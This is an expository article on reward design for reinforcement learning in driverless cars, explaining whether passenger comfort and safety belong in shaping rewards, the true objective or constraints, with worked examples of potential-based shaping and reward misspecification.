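# Whether human comfort and safety priorities belong in reward shaping, the true objective or constraints

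## Where a comfort or safety priority can enter a reward function

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward. Designers specify what the program should do mainly by writing the rule that produces the reward. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs, robots and driving software. With robots and cars especially, people care how the machine does its job as well as whether the job gets done. Passengers, for example, want a smooth ride as well as to reach the right address. A designer who wants the machine to respect such a priority must include it in the training problem, and can do so in more than one place.

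### The basic terms, and two roads

The learning program is the *agent*. At each time step it is in some *state* (for a car, roughly its position, its speed and the traffic around it). It picks an *action*, moves to a new state and receives a reward. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. One run of the task from start to finish is an episode, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1:

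return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over any randomness in the task. A task can have more than one optimal policy.

Suppose a driverless car can take its passengers to their destination by either of two roads. The rough road takes two steps and the smooth road takes three. The car gets a reward of 10 for arriving and 0 for everything else, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9.

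| Choice | Rewards in order | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Rough road | 0, 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Smooth road | 0, 0, 10 | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 |
| Stay parked | 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |

The optimal policy takes the rough road, by a margin of 0.9, although the passengers would rather take the smooth road and arrive a step later. The learning worked correctly, but the reward has no term for jolts, so they don't lower the return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe the same fault in a car that is rewarded for progress but not for passenger experience, and so may learn to accelerate and brake violently. They quote Amodei and colleagues, who wrote that leaving an attribute out of the reward "implicitly expresses indifference" to it.

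The rough road is better only because of discounting. With γ = 1, both roads return 10 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. With γ = 0.99, the value in most of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, the rough road's return is still higher, but by about 0.1 instead of 0.9. The comfort reward needed to change the agent's choice therefore depends on a number that designers often pick for other reasons. Knox and colleagues note that, for tasks with a definite end, such as a drive, it is generally accepted that the problem itself should have no discount, and that researchers mostly add one because it helps deep learning methods.

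### Human-factor terms and their proxies

A *human-factor term* is a quantity in the training signal that stands for something people care about, such as comfort, felt safety or satisfaction. No sensor measures comfort directly, so the designer needs a measurable stand-in, or *proxy*. The usual proxy for discomfort is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which a passenger feels as a lurch when the driver brakes suddenly. Common proxies for danger are the distance to other vehicles and the time to collision, which is the number of seconds before two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction.

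A proxy such as jerk can miss much of a passenger's discomfort. Knox and colleagues describe a driver who has seen a hazard but brakes later than the passenger would like. Nobody is in danger, but for a moment the passenger cannot tell whether the driver has seen the hazard, and the fear makes the ride unpleasant. The fear comes before the car brakes, so measuring jerk at that moment cannot detect it. Passengers could rate each trip when it ends, but self-reports are somewhat biased and passengers may not want a questionnaire after every ride. Knox and colleagues wonder whether later behaviour, such as booking the same service again, might be a better measure. They are confident that passenger experience belongs in the reward, but also that the concept is underdefined.

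### Reward that defines the task and reward that helps learning

Designers use reward to define which behaviour counts as better and to help the agent learn. The reward that defines better behaviour is the *true objective*. In the two-road example, an agent finds the arrival reward by chance within a few steps. But a real car that makes ten decisions a second makes 6,000 in a ten-minute drive, and if the only reward comes at the end, it is hard to work out which decisions led to it. Designers therefore use *reward shaping*, which adds smaller rewards along the way. The agent learns from the sum of the true reward and these shaping rewards.

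Choosing a reward because it speeds up learning is acceptable in principle. Many different reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour, and in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby and Zhou (2022) look for the ones that get an agent there soonest. In small test environments, they found that agents learned faster when penalised for every step than when rewarded for reaching the goal. They also found that a reward in every state is useful only if it is designed carefully.

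A hint causes trouble when it changes which policy is best. In the standard chess example, a program rewarded for capturing pieces may get very good at capturing them and lose the game. Knox's lecture slides on reward design give a milder example on a gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent walks to a goal. The agent gets 0 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other action. The return therefore counts departures from the designer's idea of the route, and minimising those is a different task from reaching the goal. If somebody moves the goal, or if the designer misjudged which steps lead there, an agent that maximises this return may never arrive.

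Knox and colleagues divide the attributes in a reward into those that measure desired outcomes and those that hint at how to behave. They advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", following two standard textbooks. Russell and Norvig tell designers to base a performance measure on what they want achieved in the environment, not on how they think the agent should act. Sutton and Barto say nearly the same, and add that knowledge about good behaviour is better placed in the agent's initial policy or initial value function (its starting estimate of the return each state leads to). *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) still follows this advice. It offers a procedure for building rewards from people's stated objectives, and says the procedure protects against agents that exploit the reward by avoiding "shaped intermediate behaviors".

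Real outcomes can interfere with each other, just as hints interfere with outcomes. For example, a penalty for fuel use, which is a real cost, could discourage a car from accelerating out of the way of a crash. Knox and colleagues argue that with sensible weights this hardly matters, because avoiding the crash matters far more than saving fuel, and that when two real outcomes do trade off, the trade can leave people better off overall. When a hint interferes with an outcome, nobody benefits in exchange. Their example is a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian or driver who is behaving erratically.

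### Why comfort blurs the line

Comfort is clearly an outcome, but a penalty on jerk can be seen as either an outcome or guidance on how to drive. It roughly measures how much the ride throws passengers about, and it also encourages gentle driving.

A penalty classified as shaping can have a formula similar to one classified as part of the true objective. Two of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined penalise the car for using its controls. One subtracts half the square of the steering angle from the reward, which Knox and colleagues count as shaping, a hint to steer straight. The other, LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, subtracts 0.1 whenever the car accelerates or brakes at all, and gives smoothness as the purpose. Knox and colleagues are confident that this reward contains no shaping. The declared purpose is the most likely reason for the different classifications.

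Other reviews separate shaping from the true objective differently. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, list comfort among the outcomes a driving policy should optimise, and name jerk, variation in steering and frequent lane changes among its usual measures. Knox and colleagues, by contrast, don't treat lane changes as part of the true objective. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA driving simulator, has a table that gives comfort as the purpose of steering penalties and cites 21 studies that use them, compared with four for jerk penalties. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) describes its whole reward, which includes small penalties for jerk and sideways acceleration, both as a "well-shaped learning signal" and as an encoding of what makes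 driving good.

Safe distance has the same problem. Knox and colleagues treat a reward for keeping farther from other vehicles as a hint, since the outcome that matters is the collision. Li and colleagues list relative distance as a stand-in for safety. But a passenger who hates tailgating cares about the gap itself, even if there is never a collision.

A rough test is to imagine two trips that differ in the penalized quantity but match in everything else people care about. If somebody would still mind the difference, the quantity is at least close to an outcome. Jerk does fairly well on this test. Steering angle does worse, because a car has to steer to follow a bend and no passenger objects to that. The answer can also depend on circumstances outside the formula. Knox and colleagues would call a reward for keeping to the right-hand lane shaping in some US states, but a measure of legal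 driving in states where the law requires drivers to keep right unless they are passing.

A policy that takes the smooth road and arrives later may be exactly right if smoothness is an outcome, because some amount of smoothness is then worth the delay. If smoothness is only a hint about how to arrive, the same policy is a mistake caused by the hint.

### Three ways to put comfort in

The designer can supply comfort as a shaping term, and the best-understood way to do this is *potential-based shaping*. The designer writes a function Φ that scores every state, for instance scoring a smooth road higher than a rough one, and each move from a state s to a state s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The agent gains reward when it enters a high-scoring state and loses reward when it leaves. This addition provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property known as *policy invariance*. Knox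 and colleagues call shaping with this guarantee "safe", meaning safe for the learning process, not for passengers. A comfort score added this way therefore cannot make the optimal policy more comfortable for passengers.

Comfort can also go into the true objective as a *direct term*, a reward or penalty that counts like any other. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) has a comfort mode in which the car-following part of the reward is twice a score for time to collision, plus 1.5 times a score for headway (the gap to the car in front), minus jerk squared. Squaring penalizes one hard lurch more than several gentle ones. The weight on comfort can be small. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, trains two networks of identical design on different rewards. The simple reward has a comfort coefficient of zero, and the complex one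 has a comfort coefficient of 0.05 and a collision coefficient of 3. A smooth ride, a prompt arrival and an undamaged car are measured in different units, and Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often set the weights by trial and error because they have no principled way to convert one into another. They suggest expressing everything in money as one solution. A direct term also lets the agent gain reward by improving the comfort measure whether or not the ride improves, as Goodhart's law warns, so the measure has to be good enough to remain a useful proxy when the agent optimizes it.

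A constraint takes comfort out of the reward and makes it a limit. In a *constrained problem*, the agent maximises reward while keeping the expected total of a separate cost at or below a cap. Li and colleagues give the version that researchers use for safety in driving, in which the cost is discounted over time. For the two roads, the cost could be the number of jolts on a trip. The designer then has to decide how many jolts are acceptable instead of how many points a jolt is worth, and someone must have the standing to make that decision on the passengers' behalf. The count of jolts is still a proxy for comfort. On any trip that stays well under the cap, one more jolt again carries no penalty, so it matters whether passengers want a ride that is smooth enough or one that is as smooth as possible.

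## Why a potential-based comfort term leaves the optimal policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping began as a fix for shaping rewards that taught agents the wrong behaviour. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap, it collected reward while riding towards the goal and lost none while riding away.

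Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* with a short row of states that has the goal at one end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so each round trip gives a net reward of 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more reward than one that finishes.

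Modern algorithms have the same problem. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross small grids with PPO, a widely used deep learning algorithm. In 20 of their runs, the agent got a bonus whenever it moved closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away, and it never learned the task. They calculate that stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares earns a discounted bonus of about 2.0, roughly the same as the reward for reaching the goal.

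### The theorem and two proofs

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward function leave the optimal policies as they were. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one such change. Their main result concerns adding a potential-based term to the original reward R:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For any *potential* Φ, R + F and R have the same optimal policies. In Klassen's row of states, the potential could rise by 3 with each state nearer the goal. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now loses 4. A round trip therefore loses 2, the same as without shaping.

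The shorter proof adds up the shaping rewards over one episode. Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. With discounting, the shaping rewards come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. Everything in the middle cancels, as the sections of a telescope slide into each other, and the sum is

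γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends in a state with a potential of zero, the first part is zero. If it never ends and γ is below 1, γᵀ goes to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot affect the state it starts in. This holds on every path, so shaping changes the return of every policy from a given start by the same amount. The whole ranking of policies therefore stays the same, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

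The other proof, which Klassen's slides set out, works with *Q-values*. The optimal Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which E stands for the average over the states s′ that might come next:

Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again inside the maximum:

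Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

Write Q′(s, a) for Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The line becomes

Q′(s, a) = E[ R + F + γ max Q′(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, so Q′ gives that task's optimal Q-values. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. The Q-values of any other policy shift by the same amount, so a policy that fell 0.1 short of the optimum before shaping still falls 0.1 short afterwards.

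### The two roads with a comfort potential

In the two-road example, arriving earns 10 and γ = 0.9. Suppose the designer scores comfort by setting Φ = −4 on the rough road and Φ = 0 everywhere else, including the destination. Turning onto the rough road then earns 0.9 × (−4) − 0 = −3.6. Leaving it for the destination earns the usual 10, plus 0.9 × 0 − (−4) = 4.

| Choice | Shaped rewards in order | Return |
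|---|---|---|
| Rough road | −3.6, 14 | −3.6 + 0.9 × 14 = 9 |
| Smooth road | 0, 0, 10 | 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 |
| Stay parked | 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |

The returns are the same as without the comfort score. The car loses 3.6 when it enters the rough road and gets back 4 one step later, which discounting reduces to 3.6. A larger score doesn't change this, since with Φ = −4,000 the car loses 3,600 on entry and regains 3,600 after discounting.

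Giving the smooth road a higher potential fails in the same way. With Φ = +4 on both of its states, the car gains 3.6 on entering the road. It then loses 0.4 for moving along it, or 0.36 after discounting, and 4 on arrival, or 3.24 after discounting. The discounted total is 3.6 − 0.36 − 3.24 = 0.

A potential-based comfort term cannot even break a tie between optimal policies. With γ = 1, both roads return 10. (Without a discount, the theorem requires every episode to end, so staying parked is no longer an option.) The comfort term subtracts 4 when the car enters the rough road and adds 4 when it leaves, so both roads still return 10. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that preserving the set of optimal policies requires all optimal actions to remain optimal and all others to remain suboptimal. A term that ruled out the rough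 road in a tie would violate this condition by making an optimal action suboptimal.

### Why designers use this formula and no other

Ng and colleagues proved that, without assumptions about the task, only potential-based shaping rewards are guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. For any other shaping reward, there is some task in which it can lead the agent to a suboptimal policy.

The qualification matters because many bonuses that aren't potential-based are still harmless in a particular task. Suppose the designer gives the car 0.5 for turning onto the smooth road and never subtracts it later. The smooth road's return rises to 8.6, still below the rough road's 9, so the optimal policy doesn't change. In a larger town, where the rough road takes eight steps and the smooth one nine, the returns without the bonus are about 4.78 and 4.30. The same bonus raises the smooth road's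 return to about 4.80 and makes it the optimal choice, so whether the bonus is harmless depends on the lengths of the roads.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same conclusion by writing the task as a linear program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. Earlier proofs of necessity instead built a counterexample, choosing transition probabilities (the probabilities of moving between states) so that a given bonus would change the optimal policy. In the linear program, a potential-based term reduces to a constant that contains none of the unknowns, so it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. With any other form, the designer would have to tune the bonus to the transition probabilities to achieve this. People often use reinforcement learning because they don't know those probabilities, so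 a form that works without them is more useful.

Forbes and colleagues prove that other policy-preserving bonuses exist in every non-trivial environment, and they build a method to find them. The method estimates action values with and without the bonus, and adjusts the bonus only where it would otherwise change which action is best. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards, it outperformed the potential-based methods they tested. But these bonuses are no more useful for expressing comfort, because any term that leaves the optimal policies unchanged leaves a car on the rough road if that road was optimal before.

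### Different rewards, the same preferences

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general way to describe this. All possible reward functions can be grouped by something computed from them, such as the set of optimal policies, with two in the same group if they give the same result. The paper calls this grouping an *invariance partition*. When reward functions are grouped by their sets of optimal policies, a reward function and its potential-shaped version always fall in the same group.

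Some programs infer a reward function from data, such as demonstrations by an expert. If two reward functions lead to the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. The same reasoning applies to a comfort potential, since adding it to a reward doesn't change what the designer is asking for. If one fleet of cars drove optimally for the plain arrival reward and another drove optimally for the reward with Φ = −4 on rough roads, passengers could ride in both for years without finding out which fleet had the comfort score.

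Because the potential does not affect which policy is optimal, a designer can use one that may be wrong. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, build a potential from the judgements of a small AI model, which compares pairs of images and picks the one closer to the goal. A small model makes more mistakes than a large one, which they accept because a bad potential can slow training but cannot make a bad policy optimal. Likewise, if a designer puts comfort in the potential, the optimal policy stays the same whether or not the comfort score is accurate.

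### A first guess about each state

Potential-based shaping can speed up learning a great deal without altering the goal. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains this effect by comparing two learners that use *Q-learning*, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects an entry after every move. The first learner receives shaping rewards, while the second receives none but starts with the potential Φ(s) added to every table entry for state s. Given the same experiences, the two make exactly the same corrections throughout training.

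One update on the rough road shows why. Suppose the first learner's table starts at zero, so the second's starts at −4 for the rough road. Both drive from there to the destination and move their estimates halfway towards what they observed. The first learner receives a reward of 14 and raises its estimate from 0 to 7. The second receives a reward of 10, which is 14 above its estimate, and raises that estimate from −4 to 3. Both estimates rise by 7, so the gap between them is still 4. Wiewiora proves by induction that the gap never changes. The gap is also the same for every action in a given state, so the learners behave identically under any rule that chooses by comparing actions, as nearly all the usual rules do.

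A comfort potential therefore works as a pessimistic first guess about the rough road. The car avoids that road early in training, until further exploration shows that it leads to 10 points. If training stops too soon, or the car explores too little, it may still take the smooth road. Someone evaluating the trained car could easily mistake this for a learned preference for comfort, when the car has not yet learned the best policy under the designer's objective.

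Wiewiora notes that if the initial Q-values are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the task. Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the true optimal value of every state, which should be the ideal potential, on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when the Q-table started at 0 or 0.01, but when it started at 1 or −1, the agent had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that the theorem concerns the end result of learning, not its speed, and that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

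The theorem also doesn't cover behaviour during training, which matters if the priority is safety. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested potentials on a grid with a line of lava that ends the episode when the agent steps in it. Their potentials were zero at the end of an episode and negative everywhere else, so stepping into the lava raised the potential and earned a shaping bonus. With a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal, an agent halfway along the route earned a bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The bonuses cancel over the whole episode, so stepping into lava is never optimal, but agents with this potential died more than twice as often early in training. A designer who gives a car a negative potential for driving close to others, and zero after a crash, creates the same incentive.

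In the same experiments, a potential based on the shortest walkable path helped agents learn faster on the lava grid. On a different grid, some agents that used this potential and had a narrower view got stuck in loops and never learned.

Most current systems use neural networks instead of tables, which makes the match with initial values looser. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that the match carries over to algorithms like PPO, in which one network estimates the value of each state, if that network's estimates shift by exactly Φ. It holds only approximately if the software rescales rewards during training, as theirs does. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) examines which guarantees still hold when modern training methods rescale rewards or reuse old experience. If Φ changes while the agent is reusing old experience, the stored shaping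 rewards go out of date, so Müller and Kudenko's image-judging system recomputes them each time it updates Φ.

### Potentials that depend on the whole ride

A passenger's discomfort often depends on more than the present moment. Measuring jerk takes several successive readings, and the tenth jolt of a trip may bother people more than the first. This raises the question of whether a potential that depends on the ride so far would still cancel out.

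Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the optimal policy also stays unchanged when Φ depends on the *history*, the list of all states the agent has visited. They add γΦ(new history) − Φ(old history) at each move. Part of each term again cancels with part of the next, leaving only minus the potential of the history up to the present. The agent can no longer change that history, so the remaining term lowers the value of every available action equally.

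Okudo and Yamada used potential-based shaping to reward progress through a list of subgoals that people had suggested, with a potential that rises each time the agent reaches the next one. A comfort version could set Φ to −4 times the number of jolts so far, so the potential is −8 after two jolts. When the trip ends and the potential returns to zero, the car gets the 8 back. Discounting reduces the value of this later reward, but the car also receives 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 per past jolt on every step in between, which exactly makes up for the reduction.

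### Potentials that are not zero at the end

The term γᵀΦ(s_T) disappears from the telescoping sum only if the final state has a potential of zero. Otherwise, shaping can change the optimal policy. Designers who write one formula for all states can easily give the final state some other potential. Grześ gives an example with two possible final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent should choose the second, but with shaping it gets 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so it prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

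The same mistake can make a comfort score appear to work. Suppose the car's final state records whether the passengers arrive shaken, and the designer leaves Φ = −4 there after a trip on the rough road. The rough road's return falls by 0.81 × 4 = 3.24, from 9 to 5.76, and the car takes the smooth road. It does so because the designer has in effect added a direct penalty of 4 for arriving shaken, discounted according to the length of the trip.

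Grześ suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero but later showed that this doesn't solve the problem. In the two-road example, it removes the shaping reward that would have offset the 3.6 the car loses on entering the rough road, so the car ends with 5.4. The potential of the final state must be zero, but the shaping reward for reaching that state must still apply.

The potential also needs care when an episode stops because time runs out. Grześ and, in 2025, Müller and Kudenko require a zero potential wherever an episode stops, even in a state that would not be terminal in a longer run. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the normal potential at their time limit and argue that the error is small. With their limit of 324 steps and discount factor γ of 0.99, the leftover term is at most about 4% of the largest potential. Their argument depends on the episodes being long. With a 50-step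 limit and the same discount factor, up to 61% could remain.

### Advice that a program converts into a potential

People find it easier to give advice about actions than to score states. A passenger might suggest one point each time the car brakes gently. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed *dynamic potential-based advice* as a way to use such points without losing the guarantee. While the agent trains, the program learns a potential Φ(s, a) for each state-action pair, chosen so that the shaping rewards come to match the advice. They claimed that the optimal policy would stay the same as long as Φ started at zero.

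Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a mistake in the proof. The shaped Q-values differ from the true ones by the current value of Φ(s, a), and the starting value of zero is correct only for the first move. In the proof of the original theorem, the values of all actions in a state shifted by the same amount. Here the shift depends on the action, so the best action can change. Once Φ has settled, the shaping rewards equal the advice, so the agent is learning from an ordinary bonus.

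Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the problem on a two-by-two grid, where agents earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a bad adviser gave them 1 for moves away from it. Over 50 runs, agents using the method did not settle on the shortest route, and extra exploration didn't help. Adding the current Φ(s, a) back whenever the agent chose an action restored the right policy. But with a good adviser, which rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues replaced the method with one that fades the advice out during training.

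Gentle braking is a typical comfort term because it concerns what the car does. Potential-based shaping guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same, so if a program converts gentle braking into a potential and the car's optimal behaviour becomes gentler, the conversion has broken the guarantee.

### A missing discount

The easiest mistake is to leave out γ and reward the plain change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Without discounting this is the correct formula. With γ below 1, a little algebra shows what is left over:

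Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is proper shaping and cancels over the episode, but the other part, (1 − γ)Φ(s′), remains. It rewards the agent on every move with a fraction of the potential of the state it enters, and is part of the objective just as a direct term would be. Grześ likewise finds that the guarantee does not hold for the plain difference.

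If Φ = −10 on the rough road, then under the plain difference the car loses 10 on entering it and receives 10 + 10 = 20 on arriving. The return is −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8.0, against 8.1 for the smooth road, so the smooth road becomes optimal. The leftover term, 0.1 × (−10) = −1, accounts for the whole drop from 9 to 8. With Φ = −4 the return drops by only 0.4, to 8.6, and the rough road remains optimal. The optimal route therefore depends on the size of the potential, which made no difference under the correct formula.

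In this example, the error doesn't vanish as γ approaches 1. The leftover penalty shrinks, since it is (1 − γ) times the size of Φ, but the advantage of the rough road shrinks at nearly the same rate. The rough road returns 10γ and the smooth road 10γ², a difference of 10γ(1 − γ). The factor 1 − γ cancels when the penalty is compared with this difference, so the choice flips whenever the potential on the rough road is below −10γ. That threshold is −9 at γ = 0.9 and −9.9 at γ = 0.99.

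The correct formula can look like the faulty one when you read the rewards step by step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split it into the plain change in potential and a correction of (γ − 1)Φ(s′). When the potential is negative, the correction gives the agent a small bonus on every step, even if it stands still or bumps into a wall, and the bonus is larger in worse states. A designer might mistake the correction for a bug and remove it, but it keeps the optimal policy unchanged.

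Reward code written by language models can also omit the discount. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes model-written rewards that don't enforce the discount correction and sometimes add penalties for making no progress. It doesn't claim that these rewards leave the optimal policy unchanged. If omitting the discount does make a car choose smoother roads, that is because the omission adds a direct comfort term with a weight of 1 − γ.

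## What theory says when the priority is part of the objective

A direct term can change which road the car takes, because nothing later in the trip offsets it. In the two-road example, the rough road returns 9 and the smooth road returns 8.1 at γ = 0.9. If the designer subtracts w when the car enters the rough road, that road returns 9 − w, and the smooth road becomes optimal once w exceeds 0.9. Under potential-based shaping, even a loss of 3,600 on entry did not change which road was optimal.

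As γ approaches 1, the margin between the roads shrinks, and the threshold shrinks with it, so a penalty of 0.5 changes the route at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.9. Above the threshold, the penalty's exact size doesn't matter as long as a smooth road exists. In a town with only the rough road, any w above 9 would keep the car parked, and whether that is right depends on how much the jolts bother the passengers.

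### A bonus that keeps the car parked

Suppose the designer rewards comfort instead of penalising discomfort, giving the car a bonus b for every step it spends in a smooth or parked state.

| Choice | Rewards in order | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Rough road | 0, 10 | 9 |
| Smooth road | b, b, 10 | 8.1 + 1.9b |
| Stay parked | b, b, b, … | 10b |

At γ = 0.9, the smooth road beats the rough one when the comfort bonus b is above about 0.47, but parking beats the smooth road when b is above 1. If a designer who values comfort highly sets b = 2, the car earns 20 by staying parked, compared with 11.9 for taking the smooth road. At γ = 0.99, the useful range for b shrinks to roughly 0.05 to 0.1, so a bonus of 0.7, which works at γ = 0.9, also keeps the car parked.

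The bonus is equivalent to a penalty of b for each rough step plus a reward of b for every step before arrival. The penalty has the effect the designer wanted, but the reward encourages the car to take longer. If b is large enough, the optimal policy is to never arrive.

### A road the sensor misses

Suppose there is a third road, which also takes two steps. It has long, slow swells that make passengers queasy, but the car's accelerometer is set up to detect sharp jolts and doesn't register the swells. In the same units as the arrival reward, the passengers' discomfort is 2 from the jolts on the rough road and 3 from the swells. The designer has set w = 2, which is exactly right for the jolts.

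| Road | Arrival | Real discomfort | Real total | Total the car is trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 9 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Smooth | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Swells | 9 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The car takes the road with the swells. Without a comfort term, that road and the rough road tie at 9, and any penalty on the reading breaks the tie in favour of the swells. A larger w doesn't help, because the reading on the swells is zero. If the car used the rough road before, adding the comfort term has made its passengers worse off, from 7 to 6.

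These examples contain different errors. Setting w to 0.5 when the harm from the jolts is 2 gives comfort the wrong weight, and rewarding time spent in comfort gives the term the wrong form. A designer can correct both without changing the sensor. In the swells example, the measurement is imperfect, and no weight can fix that. The original reward, which gave only the 10 for arriving, omitted an attribute.

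### What leaving an attribute out implies

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) argues that an agent has no reason to protect anything its reward leaves out. In its example, a robot knocks over a vase in its path because nothing in its reward favors going around it. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but can't do the same for harms they don't foresee. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to do harm on average, because the existing state of the world partly reflects what people want and a disturbance is likely to make it worse.

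One of their proposals is to penalise changes to the environment in general, or to give the agent a limited budget for such changes. Knox and colleagues reply that this kind of penalty may share the problems of reward shaping, because it discourages a kind of behaviour and some changes are good.

A robot's indifference to an omitted attribute does more damage when that attribute competes with the rewarded ones for something scarce. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes that people want more of, with a limit on how much of everything is possible at once. It proves that if a robot optimises a proxy covering only some of these attributes and settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could give up a little of it and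 use the freed resources to improve something in the proxy. A car rewarded only for speed would keep sacrificing passenger comfort by braking later and cornering harder, as long as this saved time.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which optimizing the proxy eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. It assumes that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this, as when each further minute saved is worth less to the passengers and takes away more of their comfort. The theorem also assumes that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This second assumption limits what the theorem implies about comfort, because a car can make a ride only so rough, while safety can fall much further.

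Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to have the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. A gain on the proxy is then a real gain, but the designer has to protect a long, unwritten list of attributes. The other is to revise the proxy at regular intervals so that it always contains the attributes people currently care about most. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how often the proxy is revised. Knox and colleagues warn against adjusting a reward until training goes well, but they accept revisions that reflect a better understanding of what the task should achieve. Adding a term for swells after passengers complain of queasiness would be such a revision.

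### Trading one true attribute for another

A designer who includes comfort may still worry that the car will maximise it at the expense of everything else. Knox and colleagues, writing about the fuel penalty, answer that optimising true attributes lowers one of them only when gains in the others outweigh the loss.

If the reward equals the passengers' utility, optimising it is best for them by definition. When the jolts lower their utility by 2 and w is 2, a car choosing between the first two roads gives up 0.9 of arrival value to avoid 2 of discomfort, so the passengers gain 1.1. But suppose the designer overestimates how much they mind the jolts, which lower their utility by only 0.5. With w = 2, the car still takes the smooth road, worth 8.1 to them, although the rough road is worth 8.5. Optimising the reward leaves them 0.4 worse off, even though comfort is a true attribute. They lose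 more with the swells, because the reading is wrong.

Knox and colleagues do say that the fuel cost must be "correctly weighted", and the reply depends on that condition as well as on an accurate measurement. The weight doesn't have to be exact when there are only two roads. If the jolts should count for more than 0.9, any w above 0.9 leads to the right road. But a city with hundreds of possible routes has many such thresholds, and a rough weight will probably fall on the wrong side of some.

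Overlapping terms can also change an outcome's effective weight without the designer noticing. Knox and colleagues give the example of a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty, which both penalize damage to the car. Separate penalties on jerk and hard braking would likewise count one abrupt stop twice.

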